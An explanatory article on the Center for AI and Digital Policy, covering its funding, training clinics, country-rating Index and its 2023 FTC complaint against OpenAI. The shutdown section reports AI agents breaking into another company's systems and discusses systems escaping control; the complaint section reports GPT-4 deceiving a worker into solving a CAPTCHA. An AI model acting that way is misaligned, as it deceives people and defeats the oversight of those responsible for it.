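# The Center for AI and Digital Policy: Marc Rotenberg's campaign for AI law based on human rights

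## The organisation, its founders and its idea of rights-based AI governance

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, DC. It wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence through enforceable law that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded CAIDP and is its executive director. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, is its president and policy director. The organisation trains people in AI policy, rates countries every year on how they govern AI, and advises or petitions governments and international bodies.

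CAIDP began in July 2020 as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. CAIDP's tax filing for 2024, which the data service Siviq reproduces, gives 2021 as its year of formation. The later date refers to the separate Washington corporation that followed the project and obtained its tax exemption as a charity on 20 December 2021.

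The founders' titles have changed as well. CAIDP's filing for 2022, available through Intellispect, lists Rotenberg as president and Hickok as chair. By July 2023, when both appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast episode *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), Rotenberg was executive director and Hickok was president and research director. Hickok has since become policy director. Georgetown Law, where Rotenberg teaches, still calls him president.

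Rotenberg worked as a computer programmer before he became a lawyer and then served as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee. He co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and led it from 1994 to 2020. While there, he brought complaints against Google and Facebook to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He has testified before Congress more than 60 times. Hickok lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan and wrote a book on how governments buy AI systems.

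CAIDP is small but has grown fast. Its revenue rose from $258,841 in 2022 to $924,220 in 2024, nearly all of it gifts and grants. In 2024 it had four employees, paid Hickok $79,000 and Rotenberg $76,500, and spent a total of $552,163. Its donors include the Heising-Simons, Patrick J. McGovern and Minderoo foundations, the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and individuals such as the security expert Bruce Schneier. CAIDP publishes donors' names without amounts, but a few amounts are available from foundations' tax returns. Granted's *Caidp* page lists $100,000 from Heising-Simons in 2024 and $125,000 from the Planet Heritage Foundation over 2021 and 2022. No AI developer is among the named donors, which matters because CAIDP campaigns against AI developers, but two donors are anonymous. CAIDP holds the top transparency seal from Candid, a nonprofit information service. However,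 Charity Navigator's *Caidp* page notes that CAIDP does not post its tax form on its website and has no policy on keeping records.

### Rights that a state enforces

The idea behind all of this work is that people hold rights against those who build and use AI, and that states must enforce those rights by law. If a bank's software turns down a loan applicant, on this view the applicant may demand the basis of the decision and a review by a person, and a court or regulator can compel the bank if it refuses. These rights do not depend on what the bank has promised or on whether explanations are good for business.

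This separates rights-based governance from company ethics. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI joined its rival Anthropic that month in pledging to slow AI development and paused training of its most capable models. Leading AI executives then signed a safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The episode supports the case for company ethics, because companies acted within weeks when Congress could not. It also supports the case for law, because a company that drops a voluntary pledge ordinarily breaks no law, and the pledge gives a person harmed afterwards no grounds to sue.

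Intergovernmental principles have more authority than pledges, but many are no more enforceable. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as non-binding standards for trustworthy AI. Rotenberg, who helped draft them as an expert, told the Carnegie Council in 2023 that 50 countries had endorsed them. But he judged them "more limited than what was required", because the OECD had been reluctant to prohibit any AI technologies. He preferred UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is also non-binding but is broader and has the support of 193 countries.

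CAIDP nevertheless spends much of its effort on both texts. Rotenberg justified this by pointing out that the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines were also only principles, yet became the foundation of many national privacy laws. On this theory, campaigners can hold a government to the principles it has endorsed, and law follows. The precedent supports him only in part, since Hickok mentioned in the same interview that the United States, an OECD member, still had no privacy regulator 43 years after the Guidelines.

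Rotenberg contrasted his approach with technical work on AI in the title of a chapter for the 2024 textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, "Human Rights Alignment: The Challenge Ahead for AI Lawmakers". Among AI researchers, alignment usually means getting a model to behave as its designers intend. Rotenberg's phrase replaces the designers' intentions with human rights and assigns the job to legislators. A secret profiling system may be well aligned in the researchers' sense, doing exactly what its owner wants, while it violates the rights of everyone in its files. But Rotenberg's approach also needs a way to build human rights into AI systems, and the law alone will not supply one, because a statute does not tell an engineer how to train a model. Tech Policy Press' *Can AI Agents Be Aligned With Human Rights* takes up this difficulty. Much current effort goes into studying a system's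 impact after release, which does little to guide an AI agent in a setting nobody foresaw, so the article asks how developers could embed human rights in training itself.

In the 2023 interview, Rotenberg said he had founded CAIDP "to establish a system of democratic governance for this new technology". He ended the interview by asking listeners to ensure "that it is the humans who make the decisions".

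### The Universal Guidelines for AI

A fuller version of the programme predates CAIDP. The Public Voice, a civil society project, released its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Rotenberg helped to draft them with, among others, the computer scientist Lorraine Kisselburgh, now a member of CAIDP's board. The twelve guidelines consist of two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. The drafters asked governments to adopt them in national law and international agreements. They bind nobody until a government does so, and they name no regulator, court or penalty.

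Individuals have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques that produced it, and a right to a final determination by a person. The explanatory memorandum that The Public Voice published alongside the clauses softens both rights. It acknowledges that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, and requires only that an explanation be possible. It also acknowledges that a person cannot approve each move of a driverless car, so in that case the right is only to a human assessment after something has gone wrong.

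The obligations fall on "institutions", public or private, that develop and deploy AI. They must publicly identify themselves as responsible for a system, prevent unfair bias, and ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid. They must document where their data comes from and assure its quality. They must also control physical dangers and protect systems from attack. The most demanding duty is to weigh a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it. The drafters added in the memorandum that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead.

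One of the two prohibitions bars any institution from keeping a secret profiling system. The other bars national governments from giving citizens or residents a general-purpose score. The drafters did not ban private scoring because they reasoned that competition and regulation might restrain a company, while nothing comparable restrains a state.

Only two of the twelve clauses give individuals a right they can claim. The duty to secure a system against hackers, for example, protects the public at large, and unless a statute specifies who may complain of a breach, a regulator has to enforce it. In practice, much of what CAIDP calls rights-based governance would be ordinary regulation justified by human rights.

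### The duty to switch a system off

The remaining obligation, the termination obligation, requires an institution that has established an AI system to shut it down "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In a draft that the Michael Dukakis Institute posted before the Brussels launch, the duty arose if the institution "will lose control of the system", so an institution had to act when it foresaw the loss. The final text, read literally, applies once control has been lost, when the institution may no longer be able to shut the system down. This wording makes sense only if there is a middle state in which people can no longer direct what the system does but can still cut its power or its access.

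In 2023 Rotenberg recommended the clause to people worried about existential risk. It requires whoever deployed a system that has escaped human control to take it down. "We thought that was very straightforward," he said. The principle is straightforward, but it could be hard to apply if, for example, a hospital group orders drugs and schedules operations through an outside company's AI agent, and copies of the same agent begin breaking into other organisations' computers.

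Under the Guidelines, the institution that established the system must decide whether control has been lost. That could mean the developer, the hospital group or both, and the memorandum offers no procedure for settling a disagreement. A developer judging its own failure has commercial reasons to wait, and may also be slow to recognise the failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four days passed before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the agents were its own. David Kertai describes the case in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026).

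Several American politicians want the state to decide when an AI system should be shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems and let government agencies order its use in an emergency. A similar Senate bill failed in September. Kertai opposes such mandates. He argues that officials would still have to work out which system was responsible, and that the shutdown mechanism would be a valuable target for hackers. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no way to stop a copy on someone else's machine. A narrower step, such as revoking an agent's credentials, would often be enough. He grants that an emergency shutdown could be useful where officials have identified a dangerous system and stopping it would end the threat. These are good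 objections to relying on a switch alone, but they are weaker reasons to leave the decision to the developer, because a movement that wants the state to enforce rights can hardly let the company under suspicion be the only judge.

The hospital's patients are a harder case, because the Guidelines do not mention people who depend on a system that has to be shut down. Sudden loss of access is a real danger. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in 2026, foreign users saw that Washington could cut them off without warning, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The other clauses do suggest an answer. If patients have a right to a human determination, the hospital needs staff who can make one, and an honest assessment before deployment would cover what happens when the system stops. An institution would therefore meet most of its duty to the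 people who depend on it in advance, by preparing and rehearsing a manual fallback and giving notice where time allows. This preparation would also let it shut the system down sooner. These duties go beyond the text, however, and a legislature would have to add them.

### The AI policy clinics

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) trains people to draft and enforce laws of this kind in what it calls AI policy clinics. Its *AI POLICY CLINICS* page describes a free, semester-long online course. For autumn 2026, applications were open from mid-March to mid-May, and the course ran from early September to 27 November. A Monday lecture introduces a topic and an assignment, and small groups review the work on Friday. CAIDP estimates that the course takes six hours a week. Participants follow policy news, look for opportunities to submit public comments, and research what individual countries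 do about AI. Their findings go into CAIDP's yearly Index of countries, the clinics' main product. To earn the certificate, they must also present their work, pass a 50-question multiple-choice test and sign a statement of professional ethics. CAIDP itself gives no academic credit.

Graduates can apply for an advanced clinic, which takes eight hours a week. They lead a team of newcomers and finish with a shorter test and an essay. The next step is the Policy Group, whose members contribute to CAIDP's recommendations to governments and to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the 2024 AI treaty. American law students and recent graduates can join a parallel Legal Group if they score at least 90% on both tests.

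The course has grown quickly, and admission has become competitive, on figures from the Center for AI and Digital Policy:

| | Jan 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic graduates (cumulative) | 33 | 207 | 523 | 958 | 1,407 |
| Advanced graduates (cumulative) | – | 32 | 89 | 153 | 232 |
| Countries represented (cumulative) | – | 61 | 102 | 121 | 130 |
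| Acceptance rate | 100% | 89% | 63% | 36% | – |

According to a UMass notice (2025), CAIDP's clinics drew more than 1,500 applications for 400 places, and CAIDP particularly encourages applicants from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The best argument for the clinics is that they reach people in these regions. Hickok told the Carnegie Council that many participants come from countries where AI policy teaching is unavailable or too expensive. The clinics also cost little to run. CAIDP attributed $140,406 of its 2024 spending to them, or about $320 for each of that year's 435 graduates. This figure is rough, because CAIDP reported the same amount for the Index and for its advisory work, so it probably split its shared costs equally among the three.

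CAIDP's costs are low partly because it relies on outside contributors. Its four employees could not research dozens of countries by themselves, and by mid-2023 more than 300 people had contributed to the Index or reviewed it. CAIDP pays for some of the teaching and research, including $120,780 for fellowships and $32,179 for instructors in 2024. Ordinary participants get instruction, contacts and a certificate in return for work that CAIDP publishes. University law clinics have a similar arrangement, which is reasonable as long as the teaching is good.

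Expertise varies widely. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *FALL 2025 Research Group* page profiles practising technology lawyers, a former World Health Organization outbreak analyst, and a data scientist with two doctorates in mechanical engineering who helps lead the team on the Council of Europe. These people belong to the experienced tier. The introductory clinic also takes undergraduates, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that someone can judge whether a country's surveillance law respects human rights. Team leaders and outside academic reviewers are meant to catch mistakes, so the accuracy of the work depends heavily on their review.

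There is little outside evidence of the quality of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) clinics. CAIDP selected the praise from participants that appears on its *KUDOS* page. Gesikowski (2023), who completed the autumn 2023 clinic, published an account elsewhere. *AI Policy Research That Matters* is written for readers deciding whether to apply, but it gives only one graduate's view, and people who dropped out or were disappointed have less reason to write. No outside evaluation of the clinics appears to exist, so it is unknown how many of the 1,407 graduates have gone on to draft or enforce AI policy.

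## How the AI and Democratic Values Index rates countries

The AI and Democratic Values Index, the clinics' main product, rates countries on how far their AI policies respect human rights and democracy. Rotenberg modeled it on *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of national privacy practices that grew from a few dozen stapled pages to more than 1,100 by 2006. CAIDP has given countries marks from the beginning, whereas the survey at first left readers to decide whether a country's practices were good or bad.

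Researchers answer 12 questions about each country with Yes, Partly or No, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. If they cannot tell, the country also gets 0 until someone supplies evidence. All questions count equally, so the highest possible total is 12. These rules come from the methodology chapter of the first edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020). *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes the same arithmetic for the fifth edition.

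### The twelve questions

CAIDP asks whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it is implementing them, then asks the same two questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the United Nations' 1948 statement of basic rights. Endorsements are public record. To judge implementation of the OECD Principles, researchers start with the OECD's own reporting and then turn to government documents, news and reports by campaign groups. For human rights in general, they defer to monitors such as Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

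Four more questions concern how a government makes AI policy. Has it given the public a meaningful say? Can anyone easily find its policy documents? Does an independent body, such as a data protection agency or human rights commission, oversee AI? Do the goals of its national policy include fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights? The researchers' opinion of quality often determines whether a country gets a Yes or a Partly on these questions.

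CAIDP also asks whether the law gives people a right to algorithmic transparency, meaning access to the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. In 2020 it gave a Yes to every country subject to the EU's data protection regulation or to the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention. It did not assess whether people could use the right in practice, leaving that for a later edition.

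The last three questions in 2020 were about support for the Universal Guidelines for AI, the Social Contract for the Age of AI, and two Global Privacy Assembly resolutions on AI. The Social Contract is a set of aspirations from the Boston Global Forum, which is affiliated with the institute that then housed CAIDP. The Assembly is the worldwide association of data protection officials. Governments had no formal way to endorse the Guidelines or the Social Contract, so CAIDP gave at most a "Partly" to countries whose policies were in the same spirit. It also gave no country full marks for implementing the OECD Principles. The highest score a country could get in practice was therefore 10.5, which Germany received.

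CAIDP has since dropped the Guidelines and the Social Contract as metrics and replaced them with whether a country has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty and whether it is implementing the UNESCO Recommendation. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), a presentation to a business school in Toronto, lists the current twelve metrics. The list includes public participation twice, probably by mistake. The second mention is where the first edition had the question about fairness and the other policy goals.

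CAIDP sorts countries into five tiers by total score, with the median country in Tier III. In 2020 Germany was alone in Tier I. Tier II ran from 8.5 to 9.5 points, Tier III from 6 to 7.5, Tier IV from 5 to 5.5 and Tier V from 2.5 to 3.5. Because CAIDP set these boundaries around the median, a country could drop a tier even if its score stayed the same, provided enough others improved.

Twenty-three volunteers researched the first edition. They presented draft country reports to the whole group for discussion at weekly meetings, and outside experts then commented on the drafts. Clinic participants have since taken over much of the work, under an editor-in-chief. April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, edited the 2025 and 2026 editions.

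### Canada's score

The first edition printed every answer for every country, so a reader can follow the calculation from start to finish. These were Canada's marks in 2020:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | Yes | 1 |
| Implementing the OECD AI Principles | Partly | 0.5 |
| Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Yes | 1 |
| Implementing the Universal Declaration | Yes | 1 |
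| Meaningful public participation in AI policy | Yes | 1 |
| Policy documents readily available | Partly | 0.5 |
| Independent oversight of AI | Yes | 1 |
| Fairness and related goals in national policy | Yes | 1 |
| Legal right to algorithmic transparency | Partly | 0.5 |
| Support for the Universal Guidelines for AI | Partly | 0.5 |
| Support for the Social Contract for the Age of AI | Partly | 0.5 |
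| Sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly resolutions | Yes | 1 |
| **Total** | | **9.5** |

This put Canada second to Germany, in Tier II. It has since risen to Tier I, helped by two changes to the marking. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD Principles. CAIDP said this was because they had been central to developing and implementing the framework, a reason that mixes credit for helping to write a text with credit for obeying it. Canada has also signed the AI treaty. If a signature earns a full point where sympathy with the Universal Guidelines earned half, and Canada's other marks have not changed, its total would now be about 10.5.

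Canada has no general AI statute. Yoder and Randolph (2025) acknowledge in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* that the country's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in Parliament. The failure did not directly lower Canada's score, because none of the 12 questions is whether a country has passed an AI law. That omission is strange for an organisation that wants governments to regulate AI through enforceable law. Rotenberg's presentation treats the Act inconsistently, listing it among Canada's strengths as "in progress", reporting elsewhere that it failed, and recommending that Canada enact it.

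The rating can reasonably be defended because Canadians have some protection even without a dedicated AI statute. Rotenberg credits Canada with a strong privacy law, a privacy commissioner who has investigated Clearview AI and OpenAI, and a directive that governs automated decisions by federal agencies. Counting statutes would also favour China and Vietnam, which are among the five countries he names for major AI legislation in the past year, although he describes both countries' rules as state control or state direction. An article in Just Security also recommends that other states copy Canada's rule-of-law approach, as the one best suited to the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

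The Canadian government has introduced Bill C-36, which would regulate automated decision-making and set up a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*. The bill would give Canada part of what it lacks, but it would not revive the failed Act.

### Six editions and the 2026 results

The Index covers three times as many countries as it did in 2020. Before 2025, CAIDP named each edition after the year it covered, so the "2023" Index came out in 2024. Because the naming then changed, there is no "2024" Index, but CAIDP did not skip a year of publication. The figures below come from the reports, Rotenberg's presentation, the Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022), CAIDP's announcement *Updated AI Index Ranks Policies and Practices in 75 Countries* (2023) and its releases for the 2024 and 2025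 reports.

| Edition | Published | Countries | Contributors | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dec 2020 | 30 | 23 | Germany |
| 2021 | Feb 2022 | 50 | over 100 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
| 2022 | Apr 2023 | 75 | about 200 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia |
| 2023 | Apr 2024 | 80 | over 500 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 2025 | Apr 2025 | 80 | over 1,000 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, UK |
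| 2026 | Apr 2026 | 90 | 1,483 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, UK |

CAIDP now often dates the first edition to 2021. The sixth edition has 1,739 pages and 8,546 footnotes. It puts six countries in the top tier, Tier I. France and Germany are in Tier II, and China, India and Russia are in Tier IV. Korea passed an AI law a year earlier but is not in Tier I. Canada remains in Tier I although it has no such law.

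The United States is in Tier III with many Latin American and African countries. Rotenberg calls this a significant downgrade and blames it on the Trump administration's decisions to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, leave international organisations and roll back transparency requirements. The country was also in Tier III in 2020, with 7.5 points.

Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, suggests that the United States might have done worse than its middling result without state laws. Crediting those laws is hard to reconcile with Rotenberg's statement that CAIDP scores the actions of national governments. It is reasonable where a state law gives millions of people real rights, but people in states without such a law don't benefit from the rights that raise the country's rating.

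### Promises and protection

The Index gives governments points for endorsing principles, which they can then ignore. In 2020, 29 of the 30 countries got full marks for endorsing the Universal Declaration, and Saudi Arabia got half. Twenty-five got full marks for endorsing the OECD Principles, and every country except Kazakhstan got half marks for implementing them. These three measures made up a quarter of the score but did little to separate countries that protect rights from countries that abuse them. China earned 5 points, and 3 of them came from endorsing the two texts and naming the right goals in its national policy.

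Endorsements also affected the ranking. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, finished with 6 points, ahead of democratic Taiwan on 5.5, even though CAIDP gave Taiwan the better mark for human rights. Saudi Arabia got a full point because it belongs to the G20, whose members endorsed a version of the OECD Principles. Taiwan belongs to neither the G20 nor the OECD and got no endorsement points, though a single point would have put it ahead of Saudi Arabia.

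CAIDP saw the problem from the start. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," Rotenberg wrote in the preface to the first edition. He chose to mark the two separately so that readers could see the gap between what a government says and what it does. He now adds that CAIDP relies on "objective, verifiable actions", documented in legal texts and official sources. Both are good replies to the charge of arbitrariness, but they work best for the least important questions. Anyone can verify a signature, but judging whether a police force respects the principle behind it takes a good deal of interpretation. CAIDP then adds the marks for endorsement and implementation together, so a reader who sees only a country's tier cannot tell how it did on each.

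Adding the marks also lets a country make up for a serious failure in one area with good marks in others. Rotenberg told his Toronto audience that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. Under the scoring rules published in 2020, a country with no public participation could in principle still score 11 out of 12. His claim would hold only if a separate rule barred such countries from Tier I.

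The Global Center on AI Governance, which compiles a rival index of 135 countries, found that laws, strategies and commitments are spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Yoder and Randolph likewise name implementation and enforcement as the main challenges. CAIDP could now check some of its marks against the OECD's *AI Index*, which did not exist in 2020. The check would be partial because the OECD organises its index around its five recommendations to policymakers, while CAIDP cares most about the principles on rights and transparency.

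### Marking its own campaign

CAIDP gives countries a point for endorsing the AI treaty, but supporting that treaty is one of its own stated goals, and Rotenberg calls CAIDP a leading advocate for it. He also mentions the treaty among the strengths of five of the six Tier I countries. The first edition had a similar problem, because it gave countries marks for agreeing with the Universal Guidelines, which Rotenberg had helped to write.

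This is less damning than it sounds, because an index of democratic values has to take its values from somewhere. Governments negotiated the treaty, although the Guidelines came from campaigners. CAIDP also conceded in 2020 that every survey has some bias in its focus and the framing of its questions. The treaty accounts for only one of 12 points, although one point separated Tier I from Tier II that year.

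Because of this circularity, CAIDP cannot use rising scores as independent evidence that its campaign is making people safer. If 20 more countries signed the treaty, their scores could rise before anyone's rights had improved. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty's exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect.

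### Can trainees score consistently?

A 90-country Index requires 1,080 answers, and many of the contributors are still learning the subject. Two trainees could easily disagree on whether a country's public consultation was "meaningful", though they should agree on whether the country has endorsed the OECD Principles.

Even the smaller, more expert team of 2020 made mistakes. It gave Saudi Arabia and Indonesia a Yes for public participation and the United Kingdom a No, although its own chapter on the UK described public parliamentary hearings and an invitation to comment on official AI guidance. The team also missed scoring errors for four of the 30 countries. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, not the printed 9. Poland has 7 points in the grid but 6.5 in the ranking, and Turkey has 5 in the grid but 5.5 in the ranking. Russia's answers add up to 6 points, not 5, which would have moved it into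 Tier III with the United States. Some of these errors may be in the individual answers rather than the totals.

Language is another source of error. The first team could read 12 languages but preferred English publications, and it sometimes relied on machine translation. A government that publishes only in its own language may look less open than it is.

CAIDP has tried to make the marking more uniform. Since the 2022 edition, the mark for implementing the Universal Declaration has followed Freedom House's classification of countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so researchers no longer need to make that judgement themselves. The drawback is that one-twelfth of an AI index now measures political freedom in general, and reviewers of that edition asked for a more detailed treatment of human rights. CAIDP could better test how consistently the other questions are marked by having two teams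 score the same countries independently and publishing how often they agreed. The 2020 methodology includes group discussion but no such test.

Some subjectivity would remain. Canada's Library of Parliament (2024) compared three indexes of democracy and concluded that any such measure involves subjective decisions about definitions, evidence and scoring. The top-ranked countries differed across the three indexes, but the groups of most and least democratic countries were roughly similar. Likewise, the gap between Canada and China in CAIDP's ratings probably means more than the gap between neighbouring tiers.

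### A different question, a different ranking

Most AI indexes measure something other than democratic values. The consultancy Oxford Insights, for example, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The latest edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, including computing infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in public services. It ranks the United States first, China eighth and Canada 12th. CAIDP's Index places Canada in Tier I, the United States in Tier III and China in Tier IV.

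The two results are compatible, because a state can be very good at deploying AI and also use it to watch its citizens. Oxford Insights is more useful to a ministry that wants to know whether it has enough engineers and data centres. Someone who wants to know whether people can challenge an automated decision will learn more from CAIDP, preferably from the country report rather than the tier. Puerta Pereira considers the rights-based approach CAIDP's strength, but warns that it may overlook technical or sectoral aspects of AI. CAIDP's index also has the fewest indicators of the nine he compares.

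### Who uses the Index

A 2021 presentation by Rotenberg included a plan to send the report to decision makers at the EU, the United Nations, the White House and Congress, among others. The Utah legislature's files include the executive summary of the 2022 edition, but that doesn't show that any legislator relied on it. Puerta Pereira analyses the Index as one of the principal AI indexes, and the essay *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, on the forum LessWrong, cites it as related work. None of these examples shows a government changing its policy because of its score.

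CAIDP publishes much warmer endorsements, but several come from people with ties to it. Wonki Min, who praised the Index's contribution to AI policy around the world, worked on the first edition and later sat on CAIDP's board. Oreste Pollicino, who called it "a great exercise of comparative digital law", was also on the first research team. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, called the report an essential tool and described UNESCO as CAIDP's partner in the same statement. Alain Berset, the secretary general of the Council of Europe, called it "a trusted global reference". The programme for CAIDP's *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026), where CAIDP launched the sixth edition, lists Rotenberg as presenting Berset with an award.

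## The 2023 complaint asking US regulators to halt GPT releases

CAIDP's best-known attempt to get a government to enforce its principles was a complaint against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT. The United States had no general AI statute, so CAIDP relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Anyone may send the FTC such a complaint, which is a request rather than a lawsuit, and the agency can ignore it.

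CAIDP had been preparing for the complaint for weeks. On 8 March Hickok testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing on whether the country was ready for a technological revolution in AI. She said it was not, because it lacked the necessary laws, public education and government expertise. In an open letter of 20 March, Hickok and Rotenberg announced the complaint and asked the FTC to "hit the pause button" (CAIDP, 2023).

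Rotenberg also signed the better-known pause letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published on 29 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP's 46-page complaint to the FTC, described this as "precisely the focus" of its own request. But the letter was about training new models, while CAIDP wanted to stop a company from selling them, so a lab could have complied with one request and not the other.

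BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, called for an investigation in Europe at the same time. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) described the two moves as coordinated. Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director and a member of CAIDP's board, argued in CAIDP's press release (2023) that Europeans could not wait for the EU AI Act, which would not fully apply for three or four years.

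### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if a company misleads consumers acting reasonably, through something it says, omits or does. The misleading point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The company need not intend to mislead anyone. A firm that advertises a vitamin as a cure for arthritis without adequate evidence deceives its customers even if it believes the claim.

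A practice can be unfair even if nobody makes a false statement. The FTC must show three things:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Charging people's credit cards without permission is a simple example. The customers lose money, they could not have prevented it, and the practice has no benefit to offset the loss.

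### False answers as deception

CAIDP argued that the FTC should treat GPT-4's "hallucinations", its confident but false answers, as deception. It took this use of "deception" from a paper by researchers at the AI lab DeepMind, who applied the word to any prediction by a language model that gives a user a false belief. The legal test is narrower because it concerns the company's conduct. If GPT-4 invents a court case, a user may well believe it, but OpenAI itself has not claimed that the case is real.

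CAIDP could reply that OpenAI sells the answers and controls how they look. CAIDP cited Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, who criticised OpenAI's decision to show three dots while ChatGPT prepares a reply, as if a person were typing. OpenAI had also acknowledged that GPT-4 makes up facts, often in an authoritative tone that could lead people to over-rely on it. A design that makes ordinary users trust the answers too much could be a deceptive practice. To prove this, the FTC would need evidence of what users believed, and CAIDP offered very little.

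CAIDP gave only one paragraph to a more promising target, OpenAI's own publicity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had warned that GPT-4's exam results might be misleading, because OpenAI may have tested the model on questions that were in its training data. A published test score is plainly a representation by the company, and the FTC routinely demands evidence for claims about what a product can do.

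One of the complaint's more striking examples was much weaker. GPT-4 had persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to be visually impaired. This happened when an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested the model before release, and the person was a hired worker rather than an OpenAI customer. The test also casts some doubt on CAIDP's assertion that GPT-4 had no independent assessment before deployment, although OpenAI had chosen the tester.

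### Known risks and disclaimers

Much of the complaint consists of quotations from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model's risks. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that GPT-4 could produce demeaning stereotypes, help with phishing emails and make disinformation more persuasive, and it described its safeguards as limited and "brittle". CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released the model "with full knowledge of these risks".

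These admissions make deception harder to prove, because a company that publishes a risk is not hiding it. But publication isn't a complete defence. Few people read a long technical document before using a chatbot, and the FTC does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading advertisement. The admissions are more useful for showing unfairness, since OpenAI would struggle to argue that an injury it had predicted was unforeseeable.

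Even so, listing possible harms does not prove substantial injury. CAIDP's most concrete example was a fault that showed some users' private chat histories to other people. It also cited a security firm's demonstration that ChatGPT could help carry out a complete cyberattack, and a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals could commit fraud faster. Its evidence of harm to children came from tests of My AI, a chatbot in another company's product. My AI advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. This was alarming, but the FTC would have had to establish how far OpenAI was responsible.

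CAIDP did not examine in detail whether consumers could avoid these injuries. Someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes can check an important answer, but the victim of a phishing email written with GPT-4 has no such choice and may never have used the product. That victim has a stronger argument that they could not avoid the harm, but the direct cause of the injury is a criminal's conduct rather than OpenAI's.

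CAIDP also argued that OpenAI could not escape responsibility with disclaimers. The company's usage policies banned scams, malware and automated credit decisions, and required businesses that used its models for medical, financial or legal services to warn their customers. CAIDP quoted FTC guidance from ten days earlier that warnings were "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". This is a good answer on deliberate misuse, because fraudsters will ignore the terms of service, but a weaker one for honest users, because a prominent warning that answers may be wrong can correct the misunderstanding that would make a product deceptive.

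### Principles as public policy

CAIDP then tried to bring its own principles into American law. When the FTC decides whether a practice is unfair, it may consider "established public policies" alongside other evidence. CAIDP said that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI were both such policies. It told the FTC that OpenAI had ignored the two documents' standards on fairness, transparency, safety and assessment before deployment.

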